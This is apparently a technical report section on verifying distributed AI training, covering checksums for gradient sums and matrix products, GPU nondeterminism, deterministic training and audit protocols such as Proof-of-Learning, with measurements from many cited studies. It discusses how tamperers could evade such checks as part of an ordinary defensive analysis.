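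| | Entries | Plain checksum | Weighted checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2, −1, 4, 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Site B | 1, 5, −2, 0 | 4 | 35 |
| Site C | 3, 2, 1, −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Total of the three checksums | | 14 | 53 |
| Correct gradient sum | 6, 6, 3, −1 | 14 | 53 |
| Sum with an error of +5 | 6, 11, 3, −1 | 19 | 88 |
| Sum with errors of +5 and −5 | 6, 11, 3, −6 | 14 | 68 |

The plain checksum catches a single error of +5 but misses a pair of errors of +5 and −5, because they cancel. It also misses a fault that puts correct numbers in the wrong order. The weighted checksum catches the pair because it multiplies the two errors by different coefficients, 7 and 4.

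This check detects the error even when every replica receives the same wrong sum, a case that comparing weights cannot detect. It can also locate the error. In a ring that runs from A to B to C, the partial sum after B should have a weighted checksum of 13 + 35 = 48. If C receives a sum with a different checksum, the error occurred before the sum reached C.

Random coefficients limit the chance that the check misses an error, whatever the error is. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds developed the argument for this in the 1970s to check matrix products. The check misses the errors only if they add up to zero after each is multiplied by its entry's coefficient. If the software draws the coefficient of one wrong entry last, at most one value of that coefficient makes the total zero, whatever the other coefficients are. So if each coefficient has m equally likely values, the chance of a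 miss is at most 1/m.

With coefficients of 0 and 1, each check misses an error at most half the time. The errors of +5 and −5 are missed exactly half the time, because they cancel whenever their two entries get the same coefficient. Repeating the check k times with new coefficients lowers the chance of a miss to at most (1/2)^k, which is about one in a million after 20 repetitions. Drawing the coefficients from a larger range makes a single check equally reliable.

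The coefficients have to stay secret until the sum is final. Someone who knows that they are 2, 7, 1 and 4 can add 4 to the second entry and subtract 7 from the fourth without changing the weighted checksum, because 7 × 4 − 4 × 7 = 0. The sites should commit to their gradients and to the total they received before anyone draws the coefficients. This precaution is unnecessary for hardware faults, where one fixed set of random coefficients is enough.

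Even with secret coefficients, the check covers only the sum. If site B computes a false gradient, it can report a matching checksum and the totals will still agree. B can also change the total and, once it learns the coefficients, hide the change by adjusting its own reported checksum. This has the same effect as sending a false gradient.

The checksums add little arithmetic. Computing a gradient takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 393,000 per weight for the 65,536 tokens that each GPU processed in the earlier example. Computing one weighted checksum before the all-reduce and another after it takes four operations per weight in total, plus the time to read the gradient from memory twice. The checksums are only a few bytes, so every site can send its own to all the others.

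The method works only if the sites combine their gradients linearly, such as by sums or weighted averages, including the averages in DiLoCo. It doesn't work for the median, which some schemes for tolerating faulty workers use. If sites compress their gradients before sending them, they need to compute the checksums after compression.

### Rounding and exact arithmetic

On real hardware, the checksum of the total and the total of the checksums usually differ slightly, even without a fault, because they add the same numbers in different orders and each addition is rounded. Many runs store gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, which can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

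The software therefore has to accept small differences, and larger blocks of numbers let larger errors go undetected. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by about 0.16% on average. If these changes are independent and the checksum adds or subtracts each of 128 million entries, the rounding noise is about 18 times the size of a typical entry, and an error has to be larger than that to be detected. Splitting the gradient into 1,000 blocks, each with its own checksum, reduces the noise in each checksum to about half the size of a typical entry.

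Choosing the tolerance is a problem for any comparison of training runs. *TTrace* (2025), a tool that compares distributed training with a reference version, sets its thresholds from a theoretical analysis of rounding. It found 11 known and 3 new software bugs in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework. Such bugs can cause larger and more regular differences than a rare hardware fault.

Using integers avoids the need for a tolerance. Each site multiplies its gradient entries by a fixed factor, such as 2^20, and rounds them to whole numbers before computing its checksum. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit the format, so any mismatch is a real error. To keep the checksum exact as well, the software can store only its remainder after division by a large prime. With 32-bit entries, the prime 2^61 − 1 and random coefficients from the full range below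 that prime, a single check has about a 1 in 2 × 10^18 chance of missing an error. This method makes messages larger, since 32-bit integers take twice the space of bfloat16, and it rounds very small gradient entries to zero.

Another approach is to fix the order of the additions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run that outsiders can replay, does this for every stage of the all-reduce, so a single machine can repeat the additions in the same order and match the cluster's sum exactly. Fixing the order helps with recomputation but not with checksums, because they still add the numbers in a different order.

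### Whether collective libraries check their sums

NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduce and similar operations, does not appear to include a check of this kind. *NCCL Release 2.31.2* lists new diagnostics for ECC errors, the links between GPUs, driver versions and inconsistent settings, but no checksum of reduced values. *NCCL Release Notes* (2026) list none for versions 2.30.3 and 2.29.7 either. Such a check could help detect software faults as well as hardware faults. Version 2.30.3 fixed a bug that corrupted data when a buffer was not aligned in memory, and version 2.31.2 fixed another that occurred when several buffers shared one memory allocation.

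Operators can test the library in jobs separate from training. Facebook Research's *check-nccl* runs all-reduce and other operations on one machine or on pairs of machines and compares their speed with set thresholds. Such tests can miss a fault that appears only with the values in a real training run.

Most training systems that look for bad gradient sums compare replicas afterwards. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* credits its hash checks with revealing bugs in collective communication. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* (2026) presents PAFT, which periodically copies the parameters across workers to make them equal again, and does so more often when the workers have drifted further apart. In tests on ResNet, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, training recovered from many errors in the sum. Like any comparison of replicas, PAFT misses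 an error when every worker receives the same wrong sum.

The lack of a built-in check may matter little for accidental faults. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, saw no silent corruption from communication in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, although their system mainly checked computations inside each GPU. This result does not show that communication is safe from tampering, because the protections they credit for it, such as ECC and link checks, do not use a secret key.

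### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, and Huang and Abraham showed in 1984 how to check a product without repeating it. Let A and B be matrices and let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Because matrix multiplication is associative,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side adds up each row of B and multiplies A by the resulting column, without computing the full product. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column also gives 41 and 93.

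Suppose a chip returns 54 instead of 50. The second row now adds up to 97, which is 4 too high. The same check on columns shows that the second column is also 4 too high, so the error is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and the row check about 67 million. The check takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations, because a GPU spends most of the check reading the matrices from memory.

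Errors of +5 and −5 in the same row cancel here too. Freivalds' check uses a random column instead of the column of ones, and its chance of missing an error has the same limits as for gradient sums.

Rounding is again the main difficulty. GPUs usually multiply 16-bit numbers, add up the products in a 32-bit accumulator and round the result to 16 bits. For a row of 4,096 outputs, this final rounding adds noise to the row sum equal to about a tenth of a typical output. A training step involves millions of rows, so the threshold has to be about six times the noise to avoid constant false alarms, and errors smaller than about half a typical output go unnoticed. Lei and colleagues avoid this noise by computing the checksum from the 32-bit accumulator, before the final rounding. When they used the rounded outputs instead, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected comparably well.

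### ATTNChecker

*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies matrix checksums to attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. It focuses on errors that produce infinity, NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) or extremely large values, because these spread quickly. One infinite value in the matrix of keys corrupts a column of the attention scores, and the next operation, softmax, spreads the errors across many rows and columns.

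Ordinary checksum correction fails for such values. It uses two checksums for each column, one with coefficients of 1, 1, 1 and so on, and one with 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the example above, the wrong 54 raises these checksums by 4 and 8. The first difference is the size of the error, and dividing the second by the first gives the error's row, 8/4 = 2. If the error is infinite, the division gives NaN instead of a row. In that case, ATTNChecker searches the column for the extreme value and reconstructs the correct one from the checksum and the remaining entries.

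Attention involves six matrix multiplications, which ATTNChecker groups into three sections. The first computes the attention scores, the second combines the values using those scores, and the third produces the output. Within each section, ATTNChecker carries the checksums from one multiplication to the next and checks only the final result. This saves time, but it means ATTNChecker can correct only one error per section at a time.

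Liang and colleagues tested ATTNChecker while fine-tuning four models (BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa) on a server with four A100 GPUs. They inserted one error at a time into about 5,000 positions in each matrix. Without protection, infinite and NaN values made the loss NaN in 55–100% of trials, and extremely large values did so in 0.2–54%. ATTNChecker detected and corrected every error.

The checks made attention 11% slower and a whole training step 7% slower on average. Much of the work went into reducing this slowdown. At a batch size of 16, a version without special GPU code slowed training steps by 23–40%, compared with 4–9% for the optimized version. In a simulation of models with 30 to 100 billion weights on 1,024 GPUs, the overhead was about 6.3%. Correcting an error added less than 10% to that step's time, while restoring a checkpoint and repeating the step added more than 200%,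 even assuming the software saved a checkpoint at every step.

Checking less often reduces the overhead further. For assumed rates of 13 to 20 errors per 10^25 operations, Liang and colleagues calculated how often each section needed a check to keep failures below one in 10^11 runs of attention. The overhead fell to between 0 and 3.6%. Occasional checks also help to identify defective chips. Bacon uses a simple model to show that the number of wrong results a defective chip delivers before its removal depends only on how many errors the checks miss for each one they catch, not on how often the chip fails. If a check catches one error in ten and engineers remove the chip after the first alarm, nine errors get through on average, although a chip that fails rarely takes longer to produce them.

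ATTNChecker's perfect score applies only to a narrow set of faults. All the inserted errors were extreme values, many of which would soon have made the loss NaN anyway. The tests did not include small errors like those that made weights drift on the faulty machines Ma and colleagues studied, while the loss looked normal. The method also does not cover memory errors or the large matrix products outside attention.

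A tamperer who controls a machine also controls its matrix checksums, but an independent auditor could use Freivalds' check to test a matrix product without recomputing it. The auditor multiplies B by a secret random column, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with the claimed product times the same column. For matrices of the size above, this takes about 100 million operations instead of 137 billion. The site would have to hand over every intermediate matrix, and the auditor would have to recompute operations such as softmax in full. If the site provides only 16-bit results, the tamperer can also hide small changes in the rounding noise.

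## Measurements of GPU nondeterminism and the cost of removing it

Votes, audits and checksums all depend on how closely the results from two healthy machines match. An error smaller than the ordinary variation between them is hard to detect. Most measurements of this variation come from healthy hardware, so they are useful for detecting both hardware faults and tampering.

### Why the order of additions matters

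Rounding makes sums depend on their order even in formats more precise than bfloat16. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10^20 gives just 10^20. This means (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines. The post also reports that adding eight numbers (1, 10^−2, 10^−5, 10^−10 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

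Rounding is deterministic, so a GPU that adds the same numbers in the same order with the same instructions gets the same bits every time. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, all the results were bitwise equal. Training results vary because several parts of the system can change the order of additions or the instructions between runs.

### Variation inside one GPU

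A large GPU has more than a hundred processors that work at the same time. When several of them add to the same number in memory, they can use atomic additions, which guarantee that no contribution is lost. The contributions are added in the order the processors finish, which can differ from run to run.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured GPU nondeterminism on an NVIDIA H100. They ran PyTorch operations 10,000 times, including scatter_reduce and index_add, which add many values into shared positions. In the worst settings, the entries of the result differed by an average of 3.35 millionths of their value for scatter_reduce and 5.03 millionths for index_add. They also trained a small network for classifying scientific papers 1,000 times, with index_add as the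 only source of variation. All 1,000 runs ended with different weights but similar losses.

According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a language model usually needs no atomic additions. The main exception in training is the backward pass of attention. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated this pass ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10^−4 for full attention and 4.9 × 10^−4 for causal attention, in which each token uses information only from itself and earlier tokens.

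Batch size can also change the order of addition. With a large batch, a kernel (a program that performs one operation on the GPU) can give each processor complete sums to compute. With a small batch, this would leave some processors idle, so the software may split each sum between several processors and then combine the parts. In matrix multiplication, this is called split-K. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products as large as a million, although repeating either calculation gave the same result each time. An auditor with less memory than the original site who processes a replica's batch in smaller pieces can therefore get a different gradient, even on the same model of GPU.

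Another source of variation is autotuning, in which software times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so small timing differences can lead two runs to choose different versions. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that changing how a kernel divides a matrix into tiles can alter the order of additions, while changing how early it loads its data does not. Ordinary autotuners cannot determine which versions agree bit for bit. Yang and colleagues built a checker that groups versions that provably do, so that an autotuner can search for the fastest version within one group. Yang and colleagues also note that a driver update can change results if the driver compiles part of the code when the program starts.

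Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, often on other GPUs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this can change the order in which a GPU adds up gradients during the backward pass, because several GPUs write to the same buffer on the receiving GPU and determine each token's position as the data arrives. Routing can also magnify small rounding differences, since they can change which expert processes a token when two experts have nearly equal scores for it.

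### Variation across machines

The order in which an all-reduce adds numbers depends on the network. Zheng and colleagues found that a failed network card or a change in bandwidth could make NCCL switch between ring and tree algorithms or change its number of parallel channels. They ran the same training job on five network topologies, and the losses differed by up to roughly 0.01 within 100 steps.

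Zheng and colleagues compared three training runs: one on 64 healthy GPUs, one on 64 GPUs with a known defect among them, and one on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the cluster size changed the loss more than the defect did. Training software chooses kernels and divides the model differently at different scales, so engineers cannot test for a fault by repeating a large run on a small cluster and comparing the losses.

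*OPEN-1B* gives two reasons why different chips can produce different results even when they add in the same order. First, some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, depending on the instructions that the compiler selects. Second, Apple's GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) reports a comparison of 87,840 small variants of real PyTorch models on chips from five manufacturers. The outputs agreed with those from an NVIDIA H200 for 99.8% of models on an AMD chip, 99.6% on an Intel chip, 94.9% on a Huawei chip and 85.9% on an Apple chip. Some of the disagreements came from faulty software, including 13 faulty operators on the Huawei chip.

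Number formats affect how much these differences matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tests how a model's answers change with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version. According to Veit's summary, one reasoning model's answers across 12 such configurations diverged on 96.6% of test questions in bfloat16, 73.0% in FP16 (another 16-bit format) and 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. These tests used a finished model and did not involve training, but many training runs also use bfloat16.

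### Choosing a tolerance

A comparison can allow for this variation by accepting small differences, but a tight tolerance causes false alarms. Suppose rounding noise follows a normal distribution and the software flags any entry that differs by more than three standard deviations. One comparison of a healthy gradient with 128 million entries would then cause about 346,000 false alarms. Keeping the expected number below one per 100,000 comparisons would require a threshold of about 7.5 standard deviations.

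The noise from GPU nondeterminism may not follow a normal distribution. Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeatedly summed a million numbers on a GPU. The variation was close to normal when groups of threads computed partial sums in a fixed order and then combined them with atomic additions, but not when all the additions were atomic. A threshold based on standard deviations can therefore give many more false alarms than expected.

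A loose tolerance hides real faults. One of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made errors of less than 0.001 in matrix multiplication. On healthy GPUs, repeated runs of scatter-add differed from their average by up to about 0.003. These numbers are not directly comparable because the operations differ, but a single tolerance wide enough for the healthy scatter-add results would have accepted all of the defective GPU's errors.

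Veit argues that a kernel's error tolerance should be based on the precision of the number format, the operation's sensitivity to errors and the accuracy users need. Copying the measured error of an existing kernel would treat that kernel as correct by definition. For attention in bfloat16, Veit proposes a relative error of 0.1%. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a kernel is accurate enough, but if the same tolerance were used to detect tampering, a tamperer could alter results by up to 0.1% without being caught.

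Deliberate changes can also add up faster than rounding errors. Rounding errors vary in direction and partly cancel, so 10,000 independent errors of the same size typically add up to about 100 times one error. If a tamperer makes 10,000 changes of that size in the same direction, the total is 10,000 times one change. Checking each update separately against a tolerance does not reveal this pattern.

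Deterministic training removes the need for a tolerance, because any difference between two runs then indicates a fault, tampering or a change of settings. It also lets two sites exchange hashes of a few dozen bytes instead of a 256-megabyte gradient. Ordinary hashes don't work for approximate comparison, because changing a single bit gives a completely different hash.

### Making training deterministic

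Each source of variation has its own remedy.

| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Make processors add in a fixed order, or give each its own buffer and add up the buffers afterwards |
| Kernels that depend on batch size | Use the same order for every batch size, or repeat the step with the same batch shapes |
| Autotuning | Turn it off and lock the kernel settings |
| Expert routing | Fix the order in which tokens reach each expert |
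| All-reduce | Lock the algorithm and the number of channels |
| Cluster size | Keep the same kernels and the same division of the model |
| Type of chip | Use the same model of GPU, or operators that give the same bits on every supported chip |

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance turn on every deterministic setting in PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries, switch off autotuning and assign rows of data to processors in a fixed pattern. They wrote their own kernels for operations whose standard versions depend on timing, such as expert routing. Their software also records the order of communication so a replay can follow it. These settings apply in both normal training and replays, because a replay can match the original run only if both use the same kernels and the same order.

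Deterministic training still uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data. A replay can regenerate the same numbers from a recorded seed only if the generator works the same way. NVIDIA's standard generator splits its work across many parallel threads, so the same seed can give different numbers when the work is split differently. *OPEN-1B* avoids this by computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

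The order of the training data needs similar treatment, because ordinary data loaders change it when the number of replicas changes. *OPEN-1B* divides the data into a single numbered series of 4,097-token windows. With R replicas, replica r processes every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. The number of replicas therefore affects which machine processes a window, but not which windows belong to a step.

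PyTorch's deterministic mode does not always work as expected. It replaces nondeterministic operations where it can and raises an error where it has no replacement. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got such an error for scatter_reduce and concluded that the documentation could be wrong or incomplete. The mode can also fail without an error message. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a paper on caching in language models, reports that reruns of a model on NVIDIA GH200 chips matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions, and that deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was an attention kernel in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library. Disabling the kernel made reruns match at every position, even on different machines, and did not slow down text generation. Engineers therefore need to test determinism by running the same steps more than once and comparing every bit.

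They also need a precise record of the settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results for finished models when the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernel version and the way the model was split stayed the same. Minor firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to kernel libraries changed the models' internal values by 1–5%. In an audit for tampering, the site should commit to these settings together with its updates so that it cannot later blame a mismatch on a different library version.

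### DeepSeek's deterministic kernels

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek wanted batch invariance as well as repeatable training. Batch invariance means that a token's result is the same wherever the token appears in a batch. The developers wanted results from pretraining, later training and use of the finished model to agree bit for bit.

For matrix multiplication, they replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with their own, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS is not batch-invariant. They stopped using split-K in most cases, and after further optimization their kernels were at least as fast as standard split-K in most major scenarios. One matrix product has only 24 output columns and still needs split-K for small batches. Its kernel writes the partial results separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

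Attention uses two kernels when the model generates text. One assigns each sequence to a single processor. When there are too few sequences to keep the GPU busy, the other spreads a sequence over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. In the backward pass, each processor collects gradients in its own buffer, and the GPU adds the buffers in a fixed order. For mixtures of experts, the software arranges the tokens on each GPU beforehand and keeps data from different GPUs in separate buffers.

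DeepSeek also changed how its GPUs add up the experts' gradients. In a ring or tree reduction, GPUs would round partial sums to bfloat16. DeepSeek's GPUs instead send their local gradients directly to the GPU responsible for that part of the sum, which adds them in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did this for accuracy, but it also gives the receiving GPU every individual contribution, which that GPU could check against a checksum from the sender.

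*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overall slowdown as minimal. Its developers use determinism mainly to debug hardware and software and to find the numerical causes of loss spikes.

### What determinism costs

Estimates of the slowdown from removing GPU nondeterminism range from almost none for a whole training step to more than 12 times the original runtime for a single operation. The estimates in the table cover very different amounts of work.

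| Source | Change | Scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | Fixed order in the backward pass of attention | One kernel on an H800 GPU | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Thinking Machines | Batch-invariant matrix multiplication | One kernel, compared with cuBLAS | About 20% lower throughput |
| Thinking Machines | Batch-invariant text generation | 1,000 answers from a model with 8 billion weights | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
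| Shanmugavelu and colleagues | Deterministic index_add | One operation on an H100 GPU | 161 microseconds instead of 12.8 |
| Shanmugavelu and colleagues | Fixed order in large sums | 100 sums of 4.2 million numbers | About 0.2% more time on a V100 GPU, up to 7.8% on a GH200 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Deterministic training | Whole training steps at ByteDance | Less than 0.01% more time |

The highest percentage for attention is for the FlashAttention-3 kernel. In its backward pass, each processor handles one block of keys and values and works through the blocks of queries. Each query block's gradient is the sum of contributions from many processors. In deterministic mode, the processors must add their contributions in a fixed order, so some spend much of their time waiting.

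Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by reordering the work. In full attention with four processors and four blocks of queries, for example, processor 0 works through the blocks in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, processor 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 0, and so on. At any moment, each processor adds to a different block, so none has to wait. Each block still receives its contributions in the same order in every run.

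Causal attention is harder because some processors have much less work than others, so the method pairs long tasks with short ones. In a simplified model of the GPU, this takes about half as long as FlashAttention-3's deterministic schedule. On real GPUs, throughput improved by at most 28%. Signals between processors take from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles. The more complex schedule also sometimes needs more fast memory than a processor has.

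Other kernels avoid the waiting in different ways. A common version of attention written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, repeats part of the calculation instead of using atomic additions. According to Thinking Machines, this requires 40% more arithmetic.

Slowing one kernel slows the whole training step by a smaller percentage. A kernel whose throughput falls by 37.9% takes 61% longer, but if it normally accounts for a tenth of the step, the step takes only about 6% longer. Qiang and colleagues say the other operations add little time, because large training batches can keep the GPU busy without split-K, and normalization and the forward pass of attention usually add their numbers in a fixed order.

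Even so, the share of the step spent on attention's backward pass cannot explain ByteDance's figure of less than 0.01%. If that pass took only 1% of the step, making it 61% longer would still add 0.6% to the step. Qiang and colleagues, who include ByteDance engineers, made whole transformer layers run about 5% faster on average than with the standard deterministic kernel, and saw similar gains in training on thousands of GPUs. ByteDance's figure therefore probably depends on kernels its engineers had already optimized. A team that only turns on the built-in settings should expect a larger slowdown.

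The loss of about 20% for batch-invariant matrix multiplication also comes from an early version. Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes and did little to optimize it. Results from DeepSeek and *Detent* (2026) suggest that most of this loss is avoidable. *Detent* prevents the current batch from influencing the choice of kernel and reports nearly normal speed. Yang and colleagues changed Triton's compiler so that compiled kernels always add numbers in the same balanced tree. With this change, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their usual speed, and five were faster. In any case, replaying a training step does not require batch invariance if the replay uses the same batch shapes.

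Determinism can also save time. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduced debugging time at ByteDance by 70%, because engineers could repeat a problem exactly and separate hardware faults from errors in the data or software. For a large run, the time saved could easily outweigh a slowdown of a few percent.

These overheads don't include audits on a different type of chip. An auditor can sometimes reproduce results exactly with different software. Yang and colleagues wrote matrix multiplication kernels that matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three NVIDIA GPUs, except where a cuBLAS bug affected the results. Matching results across chips from different manufacturers is harder because the auditor needs operators that use the same order of operations and rounding on every chip, even when a chip has a faster method.

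## Experiments in recomputing training steps on independent hardware

Deterministic training makes exact audits possible, but an auditor also has to get the right inputs, match the training site's arithmetic on different hardware, and work out which result is wrong when two differ. Researchers have built and tested several protocols for this, most of them meant to catch tampering by a company or volunteer training a model for someone else. The same comparison also catches a hardware fault, unless the auditor's machine has the same fault. However, the experiments used simulated attacks or honest runs, not chips with known defects.

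### What an auditor needs

To repeat a training step, an auditor needs everything that affected its result. The table gives the approximate size of each item for one GPU in the earlier example, where the model had 128 million weights and each GPU processed 65,536 tokens per step.

| Input | Why the auditor needs it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | To run the forward and backward passes | 256 MB |
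| Optimizer state | To repeat the optimizer step | 1.5 GB |
| Training data in its original order | To compute the gradient from the same batch | 0.3 MB |
| Random seeds | To repeat any random choices, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the model) | A few bytes |
| Code, library versions and settings | To use the same kernels and order of additions | The same for the whole run |
| Claimed update | To compare the results | 256 MB for a gradient, 32 bytes for its hash |

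A model with 7.5 billion weights would need 15 GB for the weights and 90 GB for the optimizer state. An auditor who checks only a local gradient doesn't need the optimizer state. Checking the optimizer step requires both the optimizer state and the summed gradient.

The auditor also has to verify these inputs, because a site could otherwise supply starting weights or data that produce its false update. The starting weights should match the hash that the site published at the end of the previous step, and the data should follow a schedule that all sites agreed on before the run. In ordinary data parallelism, the auditor can also get the weights from another site, because every site should have the same weights.

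Audits are harder when a site takes H local steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo. The site sends only the total change over the round, so the auditor has to repeat all H steps to check one update. If H is 100 and each step takes 10 seconds, this takes 17 minutes on an equally fast cluster and almost three hours on one a tenth as fast. Auditing 1% of rounds still takes about 1% of the site's computation, but each audit covers H steps instead of one. The site could publish a hash after every local step so that the auditor can repeat just one of them, but that audit would catch only corruption introduced in that step.

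### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for developers to prove that they had done the work of training a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the same method could help protect distributed training from accidental or malicious corruption.

The developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples were in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier later tests whether the initial weights look as random as they should. For each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier finds the largest changes between consecutive saved weights and reruns the training steps between them. Each rerun passes if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because a forged record is likely to contain bigger jumps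 than honest training, which tends to move the weights in small steps.

The experiments tested the protocol on two image models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps. Rounding differences were measured as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. Repeating ResNet-20's training one step at a time, always starting from the saved weights, gave an error of about 0.1%. Repeating the whole run from the same initial weights and with the same batches gave an error of 96%, so the two results were almost as far apart as independently trained models. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced this to 57%, but they didn't help with ResNet-50.

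The protocol therefore checks short segments, and its tolerance has to grow with segment length. This is a problem for DiLoCo audits, which cannot use segments shorter than H steps unless the site also commits to its intermediate weights. Shorter segments need more storage because the developer has to keep a full copy of the weights for each one. Saving once per epoch, as many developers do anyway, still kept the error well below the distance between independent models.

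The protocol was meant to ensure that forging a record took at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that someone with the final model and the training data could produce a valid record with much less. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a verifier could block this attack by using short segments and a tight tolerance. However, the team, which included the protocol's original authors, also developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

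Fang and colleagues traced the problem partly to the tolerance. Nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so a verifier cannot choose a tolerance that reliably separates noise from forgery. A forger can also influence which segments the verifier checks, because the rule for choosing them is known. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

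Audits during a run avoid some of these weaknesses, though the tolerance remains one. If a site has to commit to each update before the next step, it cannot work backward from a finished model. Choosing updates at random after the commitment also prevents the site from influencing which ones are checked. Random selection is also better for finding hardware faults than checking the largest updates, since a fault that slightly changes the weights may never be among them.

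### Participants that check each other

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* compares hashes instead of distances. Each participant computes a gradient from a publicly known batch and broadcasts hashes of it before the averaging starts. The participants then generate a random number together by combining secret random strings. Each publishes the hash of its string, waits for everyone else's hash, and reveals the string. Nobody can control the random number because nobody can change a string after seeing the others.

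This number determines which participants act as validators and whose gradients they recompute. If a validator reports that the hash of a recomputed gradient doesn't match the published one, all the other participants repeat the calculation. They then ban the accused participant if the report was right, or the validator if it was wrong.

The protocol also protects the averaging. Each participant averages one part of the gradient and limits how far any single contribution can move the result. The others check the average with random coefficients, much like the weighted checksums for gradient sums. Banned participants could return under a new name, so the others check newcomers' gradients for a trial period without using them.

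In a test with ResNet-18, seven of 16 participants behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then sent false gradients at every step. The others usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong limits on each contribution, one validator per step was enough for training to recover from every attack except "a little is enough", which required two. Two validators used an eighth of the total computation. Without an attack, the final accuracy ranged from 0.6% lower to 0.1% higher than with ordinary training.

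The largest test trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million weights, on 64 machines. Thirty-one of the machines were malicious, and four machines acted as validators at each step. The honest machines banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. The run continued from the damaged weights without returning to an earlier checkpoint. The loss recovering doesn't prove that every effect of the attack disappeared, and the attacks were large enough to visibly disrupt training.

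Comparing hashes works only if honest machines compute bitwise identical gradients. This is easier on identical hardware, and all 16 machines in the language-model test had the same type of GPU. Volunteers with different GPUs would need another way to make their results match. Every participant also needs access to the training data, so the method can't be used when sites keep their data private.

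### Recording how numbers were rounded

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) developed a method to get the same result on different types of GPU. "Optimistic" means that the client accepts the trained model unless an auditor challenges it. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most differences between their results, because these usually affect only the last few digits of the 64-bit number.

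Rounding does not remove a difference when the two results are on opposite sides of a midpoint. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, a trainer that computes 2.4999 gets 2, while an auditor that computes 2.5001 gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor uses the log to round down too.

The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding direction. If the trainer computes 1.9999 and the auditor computes 2.0001, the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down, but both get 2. If the auditor copied the trainer's direction, it would round 2.0001 up to 3. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its number is close to the midpoint between two rounded values, and otherwise records "ignore".

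Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights) on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The final weights were identical for every pairing of trainer and auditor, but they diverged when the auditor didn't use the log. The researchers also had to write their own version of dropout, because PyTorch's random number function gave inconsistent results for long inputs even with the same seed.

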